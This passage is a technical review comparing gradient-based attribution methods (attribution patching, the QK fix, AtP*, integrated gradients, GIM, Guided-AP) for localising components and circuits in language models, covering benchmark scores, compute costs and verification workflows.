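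*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of the GIM paper, compares GIM with IG using the same token-replacement test as for GIM's three changes. Across seven models and six datasets, GIM produced a larger fall in the model's output than IG in 37 of the 42 comparisons. IG did better in three, all on Gemma-2 2B, and two were ties.

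Some of these wins are weak evidence for GIM. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, IG scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets, while multiplying the input by a single gradient scored between 0.27 and 0.49. Averaging more gradients should not normally remove all the information, so IG probably failed on this model because of numerical problems or a coding error. The gap is more believable on the Llama models. On movie reviews with Llama-3.2 3B, for example, GIM scored 0.78 and IG scored 0.69.

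Edin and colleagues also ran the only comparison here that includes both IG and a version of AtP*'s softmax correction. They used GIM, attribution patching, EAP-IG and the softmax correction alone to score the hidden vectors at each layer of three models, then replaced the top-scoring vectors with the layer's average. GIM did best in the early layers, and EAP-IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. They report these results only as plots.

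This comparison can't show conclusively how accurate the QK fix is. A hidden vector is neither a query nor a key, so the published fix needs an extension before it applies to one. The comparison paper's description of AtP* also leaves out the softmax's normalisation, as an earlier section noted. And the test replaces several vectors at once, so it measures how well a method predicts joint effects, whereas the QK fix estimates the effect of one patch.

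*RelP* reports a much larger gain over attribution patching on the components selected in that paper. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the recipient task, RelP's scores correlated with exact patch effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. For subject–verb agreement, RelP and IG found about equally faithful circuits of sparse features, which are learned directions in a model's activations. Neither result covers queries and keys, which RelP always scores as zero.

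### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most recent comparisons of circuits use the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. Its tasks are naming a recipient, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method, the benchmark ranks the edges by score, keeps a top fraction at their clean values and sets the rest to their noise values. It then measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one, on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1.

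The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The main score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. A second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, since it means the circuits match the full model more closely. For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores.

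Edin and colleagues report these averages over all the model and task combinations:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching for edges | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, all activations interpolated | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, input embeddings interpolated | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM beat both versions of EAP-IG on CPR in all 11 combinations, but on CMD it only tied with the better of the two. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, a distinction CMD does not measure. Their table does not include RelP.

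Three of the combinations also have scores for exact patching of every edge, and Zhang and Wang ran their five-step correction on the same three:

| Method | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, input embeddings | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five second-order steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
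| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

On Qwen, exact patching produces worse circuits than three of the approximations. A perfect estimate of every patch effect would rank the edges as exact patching does, so it would also score 1.21 and 0.85. A higher CPR is therefore not evidence of more accurate patch effects, since less accurate estimates can score higher.

The five-step correction beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was the recipient task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.29 and the correction reached 2.15. Zhang and Wang corrected each edge separately for this test, so the interactions described above did not affect the scores.

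In September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported a far higher score for Matryoshka attribution, which trains a single ranking of components. It averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and the next entry averaged 1.95. (GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it isn't directly comparable.) Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step gives, on average, the scores of a joint IG that weights the middle of the path most heavily. Later steps adjust the scores with components already partly patched, and the training rewards good performance at every circuit size. The method therefore optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Its scores rank components by importance but don't estimate patch effects.

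Arora and colleagues also point out two flaws in CPR. Because it has no upper limit, very high performance at one circuit size can hide failures at others. It also measures area on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range. Even a random ordering of the edges scores about 0.25, mostly because performance must rise to 1 once the circuit contains every edge.

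Their alternative to CPR, compactness, measures how often the model ranks the right answer higher, and uses a logarithmic scale to give small circuits more influence. IG does much better by this measure. Matryoshka attribution either beats it or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. Compactness suits someone who wants a short list of important components better than CPR does, so for them GIM's lead over EAP-IG on CPR may exaggerate its practical advantage.

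The benchmark also provides little information about saturated attention. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, the weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from their own method but ranked attention heads similarly. Better handling of MLPs could therefore explain much of the difference in scores between methods.

### Why GIM wins on circuits and loses on single effects

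A circuit test patches everything outside the circuit at once, while a patch effect measures one change with everything else clean. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, so it raises the scores of redundant keys relative to those of the head's values, by about 65% in the earlier example with scores of (4, 4, 0). This makes a circuit less likely to omit both keys, but it counts as an error when the scores are compared with the effect of patching one key.

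GIM's halving rule also changes the size of its scores, which can increase the average error without changing the circuits. Suppose five heads have true effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, all other heads have none, and a method reports exactly half of each effect. The ranking is still correct, so the circuits are the same as with the true effects, but the average error on the five heads is 0.3, or 30% of the range. GIM's errors on the recipient task were between 25% and 35% in four of the five models, so halving alone could account for errors of that size.

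GIM's top five was usually worse, which uniform halving can't explain, because dividing all scores by the same number would leave the top five unchanged. But GIM halves some effects more times than others. An effect that reaches the output through several products shrinks more than one that travels directly, so GIM can lower the rank of a head that acts through many later layers.

CPR and verification also treat harmful components differently. CPR keeps the edges with the highest signed scores, so a method does well if it recognises components that work against the right answer and leaves them out. Verification checks components in order of absolute effect, so a harmful component with a large effect should come near the top of the list. Estimating the size of that effect accurately does not improve a method's CPR.

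### Queries and keys remain untested

None of these studies compares the QK fix with IG on query and key nodes, the components the fix was designed for. Kramár and colleagues tested queries and keys but did not test IG. Zhang and Wang tested IG but scored head outputs, and Edin and colleagues scored hidden vectors with a different softmax correction.

In such a comparison, single-component IG would mainly be useful for checking the code. Joint IG and the QK fix can both score every component in a few passes, but it is not yet known whether joint IG finds saturated queries and keys as reliably as the QK fix does.

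To see how they could differ, suppose the relative score is the product of a query and a key, and the metric is the attention weight. Between the prompts, the query falls from 2 to 1 and the key falls from 3 to −1.

| Component | Patch effect | Attribution patching | QK fix | Joint IG, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.878 | −0.698 |
| Query | −0.045 | −0.007 | −0.045 | −0.031 |

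Joint IG finds the key that attribution patching misses, but it underestimates the effect by a fifth because the query shrinks along the same path. The QK fix is exact here, but it would miss the key if the metric were flat at the clean weight, as with the second sigmoid. Joint IG could still find the key in that case. To learn which case is more common, researchers would have to patch every query and key in a model such as Pythia-410M and record where each method ranks the largest true effects.

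## What each method costs and which to use

Nobody has tested the QK fix against joint IG on queries and keys, but we can compare how much compute they need. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Scoring every head's query, key, value and output vector at each position of a 20-token prompt means estimating 36 × 40 × 4 × 20 = 115,200 patch effects. The table gives the compute for one pair of prompts, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

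| Method | Passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| With the QK fix | the same, plus less than 2 forward | under 6 |
| AtP*, reusing stored gradients | the same, plus the equivalent of 18.5 backward | under 43 |
| AtP*, running every backward pass in full | QK fix, plus 36 backward | under 78 |
| Joint IG, 5 steps | 7 forward, 5 backward | 17 |
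| Joint IG, 10 steps | 12 forward, 10 backward | 32 |
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component | 115,200 |
| Single-component IG, 10 steps | 10 forward and 10 backward per component | about 3.5 million |

The QK fix takes about a third as much compute as five-step joint IG, whereas full AtP* takes more compute than ten-step joint IG. The difference comes from GradDrop, which adds backward passes in proportion to the number of layers. Even when AtP* reuses gradients, it takes more compute than five-step joint IG in models with more than about 10 layers, and more than ten-step joint IG in models with more than about 25.

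The convention of counting a backward pass as two forward passes comes from training, where the pass computes gradients for both weights and activations. Attribution needs only the activation gradients, and with the weight gradients switched off, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The totals then fall to 3 forward passes for attribution patching, under 5 with the QK fix, under 24 or 41 for AtP*, and 12 or 22 for joint IG, so the order stays the same.

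These differences are small compared with the compute that verification takes. GradDrop adds 37 to 72 forward passes, enough to verify that many more components. It is therefore worth using only if it moves an important component up the list by more places than that, whereas the QK fix needs to move one up by only two.

### Memory and running time

Memory is not a problem on a prompt this short. Pythia-12B's weights take up about 24 GB in 16-bit format, while the queries, keys, values and outputs from one run take up 59 MB in 32-bit format. At 1,024 tokens, though, storing the attention weights and their gradients would take another 12 GB.

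Edges between individual neurons need far more storage. Kramár and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight matrices in advance to save compute, but in Pythia-12B the products would be 35 times as large as all the MLP weights, or about 530 GB in 16-bit format. They also suggest looking for ways to find only the largest estimates.

Measured times confirm that single-component IG is inefficient. On one task in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues took 147 seconds to apply it to 256 neurons with eight points each, but only 125 seconds to patch all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly. Based on the number of passes, IG should have taken less than half as long as exact patching. It probably took longer because the exact patches ran in larger batches.

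Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step single-component IG on the heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. Their second-order correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models of about this size. They don't give a time for exact patching, but it needs a thirtieth of IG's compute, so it would take about 20 GPU-hours.

Joint IG is much faster. For GPT-2's 32,491 edges over 100 prompts, Zhang and Wang report 1.6 seconds for attribution patching and 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG. They also report less time for five second-order steps than for one, so small differences between their timings mean little.

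Exact patching is more practical than its pass count suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 patches on Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds, 16 at a time. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, patching all 115,200 components in Pythia-12B would take about 25 minutes for one short prompt pair, so exact patching may be the best choice in that case. Approximations become worthwhile for a hundred pairs, or for the 14.7 million neuron components of a single pair, because either would take about two days to patch exactly.

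### Choosing by type of component

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. For a set of pairs, they recommend the QK fix without GradDrop for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. With later evidence taken into account, the choices are:

| Component | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | QK fix, with GradDrop if misses would be costly | QK fix |
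| Values and head outputs | Attribution patching, with GradDrop if misses would be costly | Attribution patching |
| Neurons | The same, with the gradient at the neuron's output | Attribution patching at the output |
| Whole layers, residual stream | Exact patching | Exact patching, or random subsets |
| Edges | Edge attribution patching with the QK and MLP fixes | The same, or EAP-IG for a circuit |

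For queries and keys, joint IG is a useful check on the QK fix because it can catch keys that the QK fix misses when a later part of the model is flat. The two methods can share the forward passes that store the activations, so running both with five IG steps takes about 21 forward passes, half as many as AtP*. If you alternate between the two ranked lists when verifying components, you reach any component within 2n checks, where n is its better rank.

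Kramár and colleagues score head outputs as well as queries, keys and values because comparing these scores helps show what a head does. For example, a head's query may have almost no effect because it is the same on both prompts.

The results from Zhang and colleagues weaken the case for using GradDrop on neurons, but the method is still reasonable when overlooking one component would spoil the analysis.

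Kramár and colleagues were unsure whether attribution patching would work for whole layers and suggested exact patching instead. Later measurements support their doubt. Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45.4% for the residual stream in Pythia-410M, compared with 4.1% for attention heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the errors were 45.6% for MLP layers and 5.4% for heads. Exact patching is also practical for whole layers because there are few components to patch. A 36-layer model has only 1,440 attention and MLP outputs across 20 positions. For long prompts, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching fixed blocks of components when studying a single prompt pair and random subsets when studying many.

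RelP is another option for MLP outputs, but it gives queries and keys a score of zero. Arora and colleagues tried a variant that lets the gradient pass through the queries and keys. This removes the zeros but brings back the ordinary softmax gradient and its saturation problem.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten-step IG to score sparse features, but IG may be unnecessary in some models. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers in GPT-2 and found that attribution patching's estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. Exact patching may also be possible, because most features are inactive at any given position and patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect.

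Syed and colleagues' method for edges needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, plus the dot products. Anyone who uses EAP-IG should take its gradients at the midpoints, as Cheng and colleagues did.

### Many prompt pairs

The compute needed for estimation grows with the number of pairs. For 100 pairs in Pythia-12B, attribution patching takes 400 forward passes, the QK fix under 600, five-step joint IG 1,700, and AtP* up to 7,800. Verifying 100 components on every pair takes another 10,000 forward passes.

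Expected gradients, one of the methods that Arora and colleagues compare, reduces the compute that IG needs on large sets. It takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each pair, so a pair needs the equivalent of 5 forward passes instead of 17. An estimate from a single random point is very unreliable, and in the earlier two-position example, where the true effect is −0.878, it could be anything from −0.02 to −2.00. The average over 100 such pairs would typically be within about 0.07 of the true effect.

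### Ranking, measuring or finding a circuit

For a list of important components, the QK fix is the reasonable choice that takes the least compute, leaving the rest of the compute budget for verification.

For reporting effect sizes, exact patching is the natural choice for every component that will be named. Zhang and Wang instead recommend second-order steps or IG for smaller models, and suggest correcting only the components that their reliability score flags. But patching a flagged component exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, although much of that difference came from batching the patches.

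For finding a circuit, EAP-IG or GIM is usually better than attribution patching. The final circuit still needs a faithfulness test, and any component the explanation depends on needs exact patching.

Kramár and colleagues suggest verifying the top components, then bounding the remaining effects only if misses matter to the user. In some cases, they suggest, a user who can tolerate both misses and false positives could skip verification. Skipping it now looks risky, because Zhang and Wang report average errors of 7% to 69% of the range of true effects for attribution patching on the top five heads, across 14 combinations of model and task. Their patching experiment may have contributed to the largest errors, but unverified estimates are still a weak basis for claims about particular heads.

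### Learning from the errors that verification finds

Verification replaces some estimates with exact effects and leaves the others as they were. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Guided-AP, which also uses the exact measurements to correct components that nobody has patched. On a single prompt, it relies on the tendency of attribution patching's errors to lean in the same direction. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, it works as follows:

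1. Sort the neurons by absolute estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each group.
2. Patch these 64 neurons exactly. Subtract each estimate from the true effect to get its error, and take the median error.
3. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest absolute estimates.
4. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

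The median keeps a few large errors from distorting the correction. If five errors are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.200, the median is 0.002 but the mean is 0.042.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same time on verification alone. It reduced the average error on every model and task:

| Model | Naming a recipient | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
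| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The random sample is essential. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of the nine cases and nearly doubled the error on Gemma's recipient task.

The time saved depends on the accuracy required. On Gemma's recipient task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect, while verification alone took 16.4. For subject–verb agreement, verification alone was faster, needing 32 patches and 0.4 seconds. On factual questions, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

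Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect is measured against the same clean value of the metric, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same estimates with the model's final step in 64-bit arithmetic, the gain on Gemma's recipient task fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. The gain rose to 16.3% when they also refitted the correction in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding in the final step can't explain the whole gain.

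Guided-AP does little to find missed components. It uses the original estimates to choose which components to verify, then adds the same small number to all the others, which barely changes their order. The saturated key in the two-position example would still be missed unless the random sample included it. The method is more useful for getting reasonable effect sizes for a whole layer.

A second version of Guided-AP corrects its estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads over 50 prompts and calculated each head's average error. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without further patching. On factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B.

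On the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. A correction improves a head's estimate only if it has the same sign as the head's real average error and is less than twice as large. The measurements came from heads with large estimates on each prompt, so they may not represent a head's usual error. Heads with consistently small estimates are never measured and so never get a correction. On factual questions, only 13% to 18% of heads had a correction.

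Learning from earlier prompts is also worthwhile only when the analysis covers many prompts. Where the correction of averages helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements had used. Zhang and colleagues also used past errors to choose which heads to verify, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They started from plain attribution patching throughout, so nobody knows how well Guided-AP would work with the QK fix.

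### From a prompt pair to a verified list

A convenient example is the single drink prompt from the AtP* experiments, where Michael gives a drink to Jessica and the noise prompt makes Ashley the giver. Each prompt has 15 tokens, including the marker that opens the text, and they differ only at the eleventh. An analysis of the attention components in Pythia-12B could go as follows:

1. **Choose the metric.** Kramár and colleagues use the log-probability of "Jessica". The difference between the logits, or raw scores, of two answers may suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the model's final outputs, but it depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks.
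2. **Measure the total change.** Run both prompts. If the model is nearly certain of "Jessica" on the clean prompt and divides its probability evenly between Michael and Jessica on the noise prompt, the log-probability falls by about 0.7. If it hardly changes, the pair is unsuitable. Use the total to decide which effects are large enough to matter, for example 0.05.
3. **Remove components that cannot matter.** The first ten positions have identical activations on both prompts. That leaves five positions with 5,760 components each, or 28,800 in total.
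4. **Test the patching code.** Replacing a component with its own clean value should change nothing. Replacing the whole residual stream after any layer should give exactly the noise prompt's result.
5. **Estimate.** Run AtP*, which takes under 78 forward passes, and sort the components by absolute estimate.
6. **Verify.** Patch the components from the top in batches of 50 and record each effect with its sign. Stop when a whole batch contains no effect above 0.05. Suppose this happens after 300 components.
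7. **Check the rest.** The random-subset test described earlier might use 10,000 forward passes to limit the size of any remaining miss. Patching the other 28,500 components directly takes less than three times as many and leaves no doubt. At the speed assumed above, it would take about six minutes, so it is the better choice here. The random-subset test is more useful for neurons and long prompts.
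8. **Patch the verified components together.** Compare the result with the total change of 0.7. If it is much smaller, the list may lack backup components, which joint IG or patching in the other direction can help find.

In this example, estimation takes less than 1% of the compute whichever check step 7 uses, so choosing a less accurate estimate to save a few passes would make no practical difference. The list applies only to this pair of prompts. A general claim about how the model identifies recipients would require testing other names and sentences.

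### Signs that something has gone wrong

Most problems show up when the exact effects come in:

| Observation | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large effects keep appearing far down the list | The estimates are missing components | Continue verifying, and patch a random sample of the rest |
| Estimates and exact effects tend to have opposite signs | A flat metric, or a sign error in the code | Try a very small patch, then another metric |
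| Components before the first changed token have effects | Misaligned prompts or numerical noise | Compare the stored activations at those positions |
| Nearly all exact effects share a small offset | The clean and patched runs used different precision or batch sizes | Rerun the clean prompt in the same batch as the patches |
| The QK fix gives the same result as attribution patching for every key | The code is using the ordinary softmax gradient | Compare the patched attention weights with an exact run |
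| Doubling the number of IG steps changes the top of the list | The steps are too far apart | Add steps until the list settles |

A very small gradient at every component is a warning even before verification, as the failures that McCann found in small trained models show.

IG code also needs a test on a metric that is linear in the patched activation, where one gradient gives the exact effect and averaging more gradients should not change the result. The formula printed in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* would fail this test because it adds eleven gradients and divides by ten. Every estimate would be 10% too large, though the ranking would be unaffected.
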